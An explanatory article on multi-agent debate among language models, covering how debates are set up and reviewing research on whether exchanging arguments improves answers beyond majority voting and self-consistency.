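# Debate among language models: how personas and underlying models shape what agents argue

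## How a debate among language models is set up

In a multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and arguments, and respond over one or more rounds. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023 to make language models reason better and get more facts right. Researchers also use debates to help a judge decide between competing claims and to simulate how people argue.

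A language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is one participant in a debate, and consists of a language model, its instructions and whatever part of the conversation it is given. It doesn't need tools or a memory store. The agents that debated US inflation in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) had neither. Each was an instance of a model with a role, and its only information about the others came from the debate. The software can create every agent in a group from one model by calling it several times with different instructions.

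The *backbone* is the underlying model that produces an agent's text. A *persona* is a character, background, temperament or viewpoint that the instructions assign to the agent, as in "You are a cautious accountant." A *role* is the job the agent does in the exchange, such as advocate, critic, moderator or judge. The instruction "Find the flaw in the previous answer" assigns a role, and an agent with the accountant persona could take that role or a different one. A *round* is one pass in which the agents speak after seeing what came before. By convention, the opening answers count as round one.

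A *model judge* is a language model that grades the text or the outcome of a debate. It may pick the winning answer as part of the debate procedure, or score transcripts for the experimenter from outside it. Either kind needs checking. Zargari Marandi tested one on five pairs of comments, each with one relevant and one irrelevant comment. It chose the relevant comment all five times, so it isn't useless, but a mediocre judge could also have passed this test.

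### The standard procedure

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) uses the simplest form of the procedure. In the first round, each agent answers alone. In every later round, each agent reads what all the others wrote in the previous round and either keeps its answer or revises it. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the final answers decides the result. When the task calls for prose, such as a short biography, the answers can't be tallied, so model judges grade the texts instead.

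Suppose three agents debate what a 100-euro coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20 percent and later cuts the new price by 20 percent. (The answer is 96 euros.) The agents below run on small open models from Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba. Their personas and arguments are invented.

| Agent | Persona | Backbone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Impatient shopkeeper | Llama 3.2 | 100: up 20 and down 20 cancel out | 96: the cut does apply to 120, not to 100 | 96: a cut of 24 outweighs a rise of 20 |
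| B | Careful accountant | gpt-oss | 96: 20 percent of 120 is 24 | 96: the changes would cancel only if both were 20 euros | 96: 120 times 0.8 is 96 |
| C | Stubborn schoolteacher | Qwen2.5 | 100: the same percentage up and down leads back to the start | 100: two of the three first answers agree | 96: multiplying it out does give 96 |

A majority vote after round one would return the wrong answer, two to one. After round two, it would return the right answer by the same margin, while a rule requiring unanimity would need a third round. C's second argument appeals to the majority and doesn't address the coats. If A had reasoned the same way, the group would have settled on 100 and the debate would not have corrected the error.

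### Who sees whom, who speaks when, and who decides

In the coat example, every agent reads what every other agent writes, but other arrangements remove some of these links. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) compares five arrangements: no communication; two rounds in which everyone sees everyone; a chain, where each agent reads only those before it; a hub, where one agent collects the answers of the rest; and a tree, where each agent combines the answers of the two below it. Fewer links mean less text to process, and researchers usually measure how much processing a debate takes by counting tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

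The pattern of links between agents may matter less than its designers hope. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight copies of one model, with each copy reading two peers. They compared fixed neighbours, peers drawn at random each round, and links learned from practice questions. Average accuracy over five benchmarks stayed between 76.3 and 76.9 percent across the three.

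Debates also differ in when the agents write. The agents in the table write at the same time, and each can see the previous round. In a sequential debate, agents take turns, so only the first speaker answers independently. If the shopkeeper and the schoolteacher had gone first, the accountant would have read "100" twice before answering.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order in groups of one stronger and two weaker agents, using ten pairings of models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models disagreed when working alone and the debate ended on one of their two answers. The stronger model's answer won 79.8 percent of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions fell only from 68.8 to 66.4 percent, and both figures were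 higher than the 62.3 percent the stronger model scored alone. Speaking order is therefore a serious confound in studying which agent persuades which, but matters less if the only goal is a correct answer.

Most experiments run only a few rounds of debate. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, collected earlier results and found that accuracy levelled off or peaked between the second and fifth rounds in most of them. Many of those studies never tried more than four rounds, and many gave no standard errors. Wang and colleagues ran up to fourteen rounds. Accuracy was close to its peak from round two to round five, while token use kept climbing. Full debates used about 57,000 tokens per question, and debates stopped at round three used about 12,000, with no loss of average accuracy. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, however, stopping at round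 three cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 96.0 to 91.3 percent.

Last comes the rule for turning several answers into one. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, a software framework for running debates, offer three families of rule:

- Under *voting*, the agents discuss for a fixed number of rounds and then choose. They may name one favourite, approve several answers, rank them, or spread points among them.
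- Under *consensus*, the debate runs until enough agents back one solution. "Enough" can mean more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them.
- Under a *judge*, one agent reviews all the solutions and either picks one or writes a new one.

Tillmann notes that it is sometimes unclear whether two papers mean the same thing by "consensus", and uses the word only for cases where nobody objects to the proposed solution.

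The decision rule can change the result. In tests with a small Llama model that Becker and colleagues report, consensus beat voting by about 3 points on three sets of knowledge questions, and voting beat consensus by about 13 points on three sets of reasoning questions. The gap varied widely among the reasoning sets. The two rules were level on one (58.6 against 58.4 percent), while voting scored almost twice as high on another (54.8 against 28.4). Voting's advantage therefore comes from two datasets and one small model, which is weak evidence for preferring it on reasoning tasks in general.

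### How much the word "debate" covers

There is no agreed definition of debate among language models. Du and colleagues had their agents work toward a common final answer, while ChatEval, another system from 2023, did not require agents to agree. Tian Liang and colleagues wanted agents to argue "in the state of tit for tat" while a judge managed the debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions and proposes its own, in which two or more agents discuss the same task over multiple rounds and can make opposing arguments. This definition excludes one-way feedback and a single agent reflecting on its own answer.

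Within that boundary they found 141 studies from 2023 to 2025, containing 151 distinct designs, and sorted them by participants, interaction and agreement. The table gives the main choices. Shares can total more than 100 percent because some designs compare several settings, or less because some papers don't report every choice.

| Dimension | Choice | Most common setting | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
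| Participants | Personas | Different personas, 53.6% | One persona for all, 44.4% |
| Participants | Backbones | Same model for all, 81.5% | Mixed models, 27.8% |
| Interaction | Who sees whom | Everyone sees everyone, 72.2% | A network such as a chain or ring, 23.2%; separate groups, 3.3% |
| Interaction | Timing | Simultaneous, 47.0% | Sequential, 42.4%; a mixture, 8.0% |
| Interaction | What agents pass on | Full text, 86.1% | Summaries, 10.6% |
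| Agreement | Who decides | The group, 52.3% | A judge, 39.1%; the group with a judge in reserve, 4.0% |

Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers adopted the usual debate setup by convention, with few systematic comparisons to support it. As a result, most of what is known about debate concerns groups that share a single backbone model, and two papers that both test "debate" can differ in half a dozen ways. ChatEval, unusually, compares three versions of the procedure while keeping almost everything else fixed, so a difference in results has few possible causes. Its three debaters, Alice, Bob and Carol, use the same backbone. They speak in turn in the first version and all at once in the second, and in the third a summarizer also condenses each round.

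MALLM lets a user set up a debate by choosing one of three persona settings (none, experts suited to the task, or profiles based on the "Big Five" personality traits), one of three response styles (neutral, critical or step by step), one of four patterns for which agents see each other's messages, and one of four decision rules. These options give 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 144 debate procedures. Becker and colleagues ran each one a hundred times, always with three agents on one Llama model, so the count does not include different underlying models or group sizes.

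Small changes to the instructions can considerably affect how well agents perform. On a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions, agents with the critical style scored 61.4 percent, neutral agents 58.6 percent and step-by-step agents 52.2 percent. The critical style's lead over the neutral style is within the variation between repeated runs. The step-by-step style's drop is larger, and Becker and colleagues suspect that its rigid format caused it.

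### Three uses, three kinds of success

The coat example illustrates the first use, getting a better answer. A debate succeeds at this when the group's final answer is right more often than the answer from a method that needs less computation, regardless of how well the agents argued.

The second use of debate is to help a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decide whether a claim is correct. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, treat this as a separate method from round-robin discussion with a vote. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model rules on whether the solution is right. Only the judge's verdicts count, so the debate can succeed without improving any solution. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which the judge hears one adviser and no opponent. On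 programming and logic problems, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of models, and debate made no difference in the other two.

Studies with human judges use the same measure. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people rate claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing AI advice. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser, who argued for the right answer only half the time, lowered it by 1.3 percent. Model judges are less dependable. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

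The third use is to simulate or study argument itself, where a correct answer may not exist. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people discussing contested topics in 697 groups of four, along with each person's private opinion before and after. They then built an agent to stand in for each participant and compared how the agents' opinions and the people's opinions changed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison with 391 people who read three messages from their peers. A simulation succeeds when its agents shift as the real people did, including when those people stayed stubborn or wrong. Agreement that would look like progress in a mathematics debate can therefore count as a fault. Before any extra training, the agents in *DEBATE* converged far more than the humans did.

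Other work in this third group measures the conversation directly. Zargari Marandi counts how often an agent mentions a peer together with a word such as "agree" or "challenge", and measures how little vocabulary the agents' arguments share and how much their numerical forecasts converge. These metrics don't assess the quality of the forecasts.

### Self-consistency and matched budgets

Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers. If debate does better than a single answer from one model, the improvement may come from the discussion or from the extra attempts. Researchers usually check by comparing debate with *self-consistency*, a method Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompt a model to reason step by step, sample several independent responses to a question, and keep the most common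 final answer. The idea is that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The method needs answers that a program can match against one another, so it does not carry over directly to essays. It also does not help when a model makes the same mistake most of the time, because the most common answer is then wrong.

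A comparison has a *matched budget* when debate and the method it is compared with get the same number of generated answers or, more strictly, the same number of tokens. Ferreira and colleagues match answers. They compare three agents debating over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples. For mixed-model groups, they draw the samples from the same models in the same proportions. Debate then generates 1.06 times as many tokens as sampling, but debaters also have to read one another. With that reading included, debate used 3.4 times the tokens and took 1.6 times as long. Matching by answers is therefore an easier test for debate than matching by tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of seven methods that counted both input and output tokens and limited each method to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens.

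## The case that exchanging arguments improves answers

Supporters of debate think that exchanging arguments can help on questions a model usually gets wrong, where self-consistency can't. An agent that reads a peer's working may recognise a good step that it would rarely produce if asked again, such as applying the second price change to 120 euros and not to 100. A vote can't use that step, because it counts only the final answers. For debate to do better, one agent has to produce the useful step, and the others have to tell it apart from a plausible wrong one.

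### The experiments of 2023

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, debate for two rounds on six tasks. They compared debate with a single answer, with self-reflection (one model criticising and revising its own answer) and, on three of the tasks, with a majority vote among three copies.

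| Task | Single answer | Self-reflection | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| School mathematics (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Choosing chess moves (chess engine's score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Facts in biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Naming a legal chess move (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

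Debate came first every time. Its lead over the vote on arithmetic is much larger than the reported margins of error, but its 4-point lead on school mathematics, measured on 100 problems, is about as large as those margins. The vote also counted only three answers, while debate generated at least six. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three tasks because they considered the responses hard to compare, which is true of biographies but not of multiple-choice questions.

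These scores can't show that the arguments caused the improvement. A few debates in which every agent started out wrong and the group still ended up right are more suggestive. In one, ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute if a 20-minute restart interrupts it at 40 percent and it then has to begin again. ChatGPT forgot that the download starts over and answered 120 minutes. Bard answered 100, but had noted in its reasoning that the whole file takes 100 minutes. After reading this, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 to get the correct answer, 160. A vote could not have produced 160, since neither agent had proposed it. However, one case can't rule out that ChatGPT would have corrected itself on a second attempt anyway. On 20 such problems, Bard solved 11, ChatGPT 14 and the pair 17.

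In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Tian Liang and colleagues (2023) suggest that asking a model again might not be enough because of "degeneration of thought," in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong. To address this, they have one debater answer and tell a second to disagree. A judge either ends the debate when it finds a correct solution or picks an answer after the last round.

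Their main example is a question about how many turns a circle makes when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of three. When GPT-3.5 reflected on its answer of three, it concluded that it had used the correct formula and kept its answer. In the debate, the opponent pointed out the extra turn and the judge accepted it.

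On 200 counter-intuitive problems of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 percent alone, 27.5 with self-reflection, 29.5 with self-consistency and 37.0 with debate. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 51.0 alone. Liang and colleagues also tested translation from Chinese, using sentences that are mistranslated when taken literally, such as one about "eating up" an enemy division. Human raters scored the translations from 1 to 5. When a single word was ambiguous, debate averaged 3.78 and self-reflection 3.43. When the sentence structure was ambiguous, the gap was 0.21 for one kind of ambiguity and 0.04 for the other.

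Both tasks favour debate. Liang and colleagues chose questions on which the first intuition is usually wrong, so an opponent who always disagrees will be right unusually often. Later work with newer models doesn't support the general claim that debate prevents models from getting stuck as they do when reflecting alone. In one comparison in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of a model that revised their answers in isolation reached 65.3 percent accuracy, against 62.0 percent for copies that read one another's responses.

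### Debate as inference about hidden concepts

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, turned the case for debate into a theorem. They suppose that behind every response lies a *concept*, meaning a way of understanding the task. In the coat example, one concept is "each percentage applies to the current price" and another is "equal percentages cancel". An agent doesn't know which concept is right. It begins with some belief in each and revises it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, with every response as a piece of evidence:

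belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × P(task | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × … × P(response n | concept)

Here ∝ means "in proportion to", and P(response | concept) is the probability that someone with that concept would write that response.

An example with invented numbers shows what exchanging arguments adds to a vote. Suppose an agent gives the two concepts even odds and then reads the three opening answers: 100, 96 and 100. Suppose also that a bare "100" is four times as likely from someone who thinks the percentages cancel, and a bare "96" is four times as likely from someone who doesn't. The odds are then 4 to 16 against the right concept, so the agent's belief in it falls from 50 to 20 percent and the majority prevails, as it would in a vote. But the accountant also wrote that 20 percent of 120 is 24. If the accountant's answer and argument together are forty times as likely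 under the right concept, they outweigh the two bare answers: the odds become 40 to 16 in favour of the right concept, and the agent's belief in it rises to 71 percent.

The theorem needs these assumptions:

- Once an agent has settled on a concept, its response depends only on that concept and on the model itself.
- The right concept leads to right answers more often than any other concept does.
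- The task is more probable under the right concept than under any other.
- Every agent gives every concept some chance at the start.
- Given the concept, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one opening response fits the right concept better than it fits any other. Later papers call this response a "correct seed".

Under these conditions, Hu and colleagues prove that the debate's final answer is right more often than a majority vote on the opening answers. The proof doesn't cover a vote given the same budget as the debate. It also holds only on average, so a seed can still lose on any given question. In the first set of numbers above, for example, the bare "96" qualifies as a seed, but the agent still moves toward the wrong concept.

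Without a seed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agents may reinforce one another's wrong reading. The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail when agents copy each other or share strong biases, and they defend it for responses that agents write in parallel. But copies of one model share their biases from the start, and from the second round on every agent has read the others' responses. If the schoolteacher says "100" only because the shopkeeper did, the second "100" adds no evidence, but the formula still gives it full weight. If "100" had been counted only once, the answers 100 and 96 alone would have left the odds even. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), which uses the same theory, concludes that correlated responses can entrench a shared misconception.

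Hu and colleagues compared debate among seven agents, lasting up to ten rounds, with a vote among seven answers, on tasks where models judge text or answer questions. Across 22 pairings of model and dataset, debate won 15, lost 6 and tied 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six datasets, with the largest gain on an instruction-following dataset, where accuracy rose from 77.8 to 81.8 percent. The largest change overall was a drop from 81.8 to 74.0 percent for Llama 3.1 on reasoning questions. Most of the differences are within the reported standard errors, and a ten-round debate generates about ten times as many answers as the vote used. On one dataset examined closely, most groups were unanimous after two rounds, with either all seven agents right or all seven wrong, as one would expect if debate amplifies whichever answer gets ahead.

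A rival theory, in which agents merely count one another's answers, predicts no average gain from debate. Two papers from January 2026 identify additions to that theory that would produce one. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, agents attach a confidence score to their answers, and debate improves them on average if higher confidence goes with being right. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, each agent adds a private critique of what it has read, and training for debate shifts the critique toward the right answer. The critique raises an agent's belief in the right answer on average only if it gives that answer more weight than the agent already does, so being better than chance isn't enough. For example, an agent that gives the right answer a 40 percent chance needs a critique that puts more than 40 percent of its weight on that answer.

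### Right answers that lose the vote

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether small models meet this kind of condition. In five-round debates among four agents, Qwen3-4B consistently did better than the opening vote, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-3B did not improve on it. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Qwen2.5 result averages four sets of questions and the Qwen3 result only two of them.

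Their explanation starts from questions on which some agent has the right answer but the vote goes the other way. They call the share of such questions *recoverable headroom*. Debate beats the opening vote if it rescues more of these answers, plus any that nobody had at first, than it spoils among the questions the vote already got right. One of their experiments used 300 exam questions and four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, made by adding random noise to the model's internal numbers and chosen to complement one another. Converted from percentages into questions, the result was:

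| Opening answers | Questions | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| The vote was right | 217 | 211 |
| Some agent was right, but the vote was wrong | 35 | 16 |
| No agent was right | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 300 | 229 |

The gain of 12 questions, or 4 points, came almost entirely from questions where agents with the right answer had been outvoted. On more than half of those questions, the right answer was still outvoted after debate. When no agent had the right answer at first, as in the download problem, debate produced it on only 2 of 48 questions.

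Discussion also eliminates some correct answers. Averaged over four ways of choosing the agents and five sets of questions, the share of unanimous groups rose from 66 to 96 percent over five rounds. The share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84.0 to 79.3 percent, while the accuracy of the vote rose only from 76.1 to 78.2 percent.

Zhao and colleagues describe a model's final choice using a weight for each answer, which adds together the model's initial leaning toward it, the number of agents proposing it, and any evidence the model finds for it by checking. If three agents propose a wrong answer, one proposes the right one, and the model has no initial leaning, it will choose the right answer only if the evidence for that answer outweighs the two extra supporters. In their experiments, when an agent had started out wrong, a real response from a correct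 peer was typically worth about two short supporting messages on graduate-level science questions and more than three on exam questions.

The best direct evidence that agents respond to the content of an argument, and not only to the support it gives an answer, comes from Zhao and colleagues. They removed every mention of the answer from correct and incorrect explanations, matched them for length and showed them to agents. In all four combinations of model and dataset, agents favoured the right answer more after seeing the correct explanation than after seeing the incorrect one. In the weakest case, the difference corresponds to odds about seven times as high. A related test is less convincing because an agent that simply follows its peers would show the same pattern. In that test, three messages backing the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5 to 65.5 percent on average, but similar messages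 that withheld the answer had no effect.

Ordinary debate scored higher on average than a vote among 20 independent answers with a comparable budget. Debate averaged 74.8 percent and the vote 71.6 on Qwen3-4B, while on OLMo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the averages were 60.1 and 58.2. Much of the Qwen lead comes from one set of 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50 percent and the vote 30. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Having right answers available also isn't enough for debate to help. On competition mathematics, each OLMo group started with right answers that were outvoted on 3 to 6 percent of questions, yet each scored slightly lower after debate than in its opening vote.

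### Consulting a peer only when unsure

If debate mostly helps on a small share of questions and does some damage on the rest, it makes sense to debate selectively. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LASE that does this. A leader agent first answers alone, and the system checks the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. If they are all high, the answer stands. If not, one peer challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, the leader receives input from a supporting peer, and then possibly from an expert agent. Only the leader reads the other agents' responses, so a wrong majority cannot form.

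The confidence signal helps predict whether an answer is right. Among 2,000 mathematics answers, those in which every answer token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5 percent of the time. Those whose least likely token had a probability below 0.5 were right 50.9 percent of the time.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with average tokens per question in brackets. "MATH" is a collection of competition problems.

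| Model and questions | Single answer | Vote among seven | Debate among three | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH sample | 80.0 (700) | 86.4 (5,200) | 74.8 (11,800) | 87.2 (1,100) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, school mathematics | 88.4 (400) | 91.2 (2,600) | 88.6 (5,600) | 93.4 (400) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH sample | 73.0 (1,000) | 73.8 (7,300) | 73.8 (16,100) | 74.2 (1,800) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8 (1,600) | 84.7 (11,700) | 86.4 (29,100) | 86.6 (2,600) |

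The saving in tokens is large and consistent. The gains in accuracy over voting are mostly small, and the 0.8-point gain on the 500-problem MATH sample amounts to four problems. Oddly, GPT-4.1 mini scored higher on the hardest problems than on the mixed sample, which may point to a grading problem. Ordinary debate did worse than a single answer in the first row, so the results favour brief, targeted criticism over open discussion. They don't isolate the value of the peer's argument, because none of the three methods used for comparison lets an uncertain leader try again without one.

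### Debate before a judge

Debate can also help when its aim is to inform a judge, because the debaters may have information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues (2024) had two stronger models argue for opposite answers to a question while a weaker judge, with less information, decided between them. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judge more accurate, which suggests that the truth was easier to argue for. Kenton and colleagues (2024) then tried a wider range of tasks. According to the summary of their findings in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), debate worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. Results on other tasks were mixed, and extra turns of debate brought no significant benefit. Quoting a hidden article gives the judge new facts, which two copies of a model debating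 arithmetic can't do for each other because they start with the same information.

Newer results with human judges also favour debate, though the samples are small. In one setting of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they heard a debate (p = 0.028), while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Part of the rise may be regression to the mean, since the judges who heard the debate started below chance. When several people judged the same debate and voted, their accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent.

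## The case that voting accounts for the improvement

Sceptics think that most of the gain over a single answer comes from the vote at the end of a typical debate, not from the discussion before it. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 64.8 percent of the time with three agents and 73.3 percent with nine.

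Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, make the fullest case that voting accounts for the improvement. They present a mathematical model in which discussion does not, on average, change what agents believe, and they compare votes taken before and after real debates.

### A model of agents that only count

In the model, each agent holds a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one is right with probability 0.6. After each round, the agent adds one to the count of each answer it has read. The counts represent whatever makes a language model lean toward one answer while sometimes giving another, though real agents don't keep such counts.

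Suppose this agent reads the answers of three peers, each of them also right with probability 0.6. There are four possible outcomes:

| Peers who are right | Probability | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6, 7 | 46.2% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7, 6 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8, 5 | 61.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9, 4 | 69.2% |

The agent usually becomes more confident in the right answer, but its drops in confidence are larger on average than its gains. It reads an average of 1.8 right answers, so its expected belief is (6 + 1.8)/13 = 7.8/13 = 0.6, the same as at the start.

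The same thing happens with other numbers. If an agent's counts add up to *A*, its belief in the right answer is *p*, and it reads *n* peers who are right with average probability *q*, then:

expected new belief = (*Ap* + *nq*) / (*A* + *n*)

When *q* equals *p*, this simplifies to *p*. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*. The same argument applies in each round, so more rounds don't help either.

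The condition that peers are on average as reliable as the agent holds for copies of one model that all read one another. It can fail in mixed groups, such as Zhang, Cui and colleagues' two-model debates or those in Ferreira and colleagues' study of 23 models. If the three peers were right 80 percent of the time, the agent's expected belief would rise to 8.4/13, or 65 percent. But the stronger agents would tend to lose accuracy by reading the weaker one. Choi and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of the whole group's belief stays constant on average even then.

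A vote after the discussion can be slightly less accurate than a vote before it. Suppose three agents each start with counts of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, and each adds all three opening answers, including its own, to its counts. They now have identical beliefs, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and a second vote is right 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the first.

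Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. It doesn't have to be more likely than all the wrong answers combined. For agents that are right with probability *p* above one half, their guarantee for a vote among *N* of them is:

P(vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − ½)²)

This guarantee is weak for groups of the usual size. For five agents with *p* = 0.6, it is only 9.5 percent, while the majority is actually right 68.3 percent of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each of three agents is right 40 percent of the time on a two-answer question, their vote is right only 35.2 percent of the time.

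The model's main weakness is that it counts every answer equally, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. In Hu and colleagues' theory, a good argument can outweigh two answers given without reasoning. The martingale result therefore applies only to agents that merely count answers, which gain nothing on average from debate. Zhao and colleagues' test with the answers removed suggests that language models do more than count.

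### Votes before and after debate

To see how much discussion adds in practice, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. They recorded the vote on the opening answers, then let the agents discuss. The table gives average accuracy in percent when each agent reads all the others' answers.

| Model | Single answer | Vote on opening answers | After 2 rounds of discussion | After 3 | After 5 |
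|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |

After two rounds, debate beats a single answer for both models, but it loses to a vote on the same agents' opening answers. The vote always uses less compute, because the debate starts with those answers and then generates more.

The size of the gap depends heavily on one set of questions. On 100 arithmetic problems, the Qwen agents' opening vote was right 99 percent of the time, and discussion cut this to 76 percent and then to 67. That is below the 81 percent a single agent scored and worse than the count model predicts. On the other six sets, the Qwen vote and two rounds of discussion are level, averaging 73.2 and 73.4 percent. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when the arithmetic set is excluded. Voting and debate were also level on school mathematics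 for a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 94.3 and 94.0 percent.

Choi and colleagues then changed the debate to favor correct answers. When they froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, average accuracy for Qwen rose to about 83 percent, well above the vote. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon right answers. In two practical alternatives, agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or switched to the majority answer 30 percent of the time. Either change raised accuracy after two rounds from 73.3 to about 76.3 percent. Both make a debate more like a vote, and neither reached the opening vote's 76.9 percent.

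A vote doesn't work for prose, so Choi and colleagues measured how many words the best agent's summary shared with a reference summary on 30 news articles. The score was 27.6 for the best single agent and 28.3 after three rounds of discussion, which is too small a difference on too few articles to support either side.

The voting explanation appeared soon after the debate method. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated Du and colleagues' school mathematics experiment with GPT-3.5 and the same instructions. They used all 1,319 test problems rather than the original 100, and compared debate with self-consistency using the same number of answers for each.

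| Answers generated | Self-consistency | Debate among three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Du and colleagues had compared debate with a vote among three answers, and debate still comes out slightly ahead in that comparison. It loses to a vote among six or nine answers, and the gap widens because the third round of debate adds nothing while the extra samples keep improving the vote. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is better understood as a way to make several answers consistent than as critique. They tested one old model on one kind of problem, so these results alone wouldn't settle much.

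### Five debate methods and a simpler prompt

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five debate methods, including ChatEval and the methods of Du and Liang, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with four models, for a total of 36 settings per method. They mainly compared each method with a single agent told to think step by step. No debate method did significantly better than this agent in more than 20 percent of the settings. Four did so in roughly 15 percent, and Liang and colleagues' method did so in none.

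The results for GPT-4o mini show why earlier papers could still report improvements. Accuracy is in percent. "Exam questions" covers two multiple-choice benchmarks, the second harder than the first.

| Method | Exam questions | Harder exam questions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 91.1 | 71.7 |
| Step by step | 80.7 | 62.8 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
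| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 95.7 | 74.0 |
| Du and colleagues' debate | 74.7 | 62.8 | 94.9 | 75.4 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 62.2 | 93.6 | 69.4 |

Both debate methods beat a direct answer in most columns, and across all five debate methods and nine benchmarks, debate did so in 34 of 45 comparisons with this model. The advantage mostly disappears when the model answering alone is given one sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning, and self-consistency does better still. Du and colleagues' debate method did beat self-consistency on competition mathematics. With similar numbers of tokens, self-consistency usually stayed ahead of debate, and adding agents or rounds mostly left debate's accuracy flat or lower.

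This comparison is partly unfair to debate because Zhang and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method and ChatEval without telling the agents to reason step by step. Adding that instruction improved both methods, so some of the gap comes from the difference in prompts. That difference can't explain all of it, because the other three methods already included step-by-step reasoning and also rarely won.

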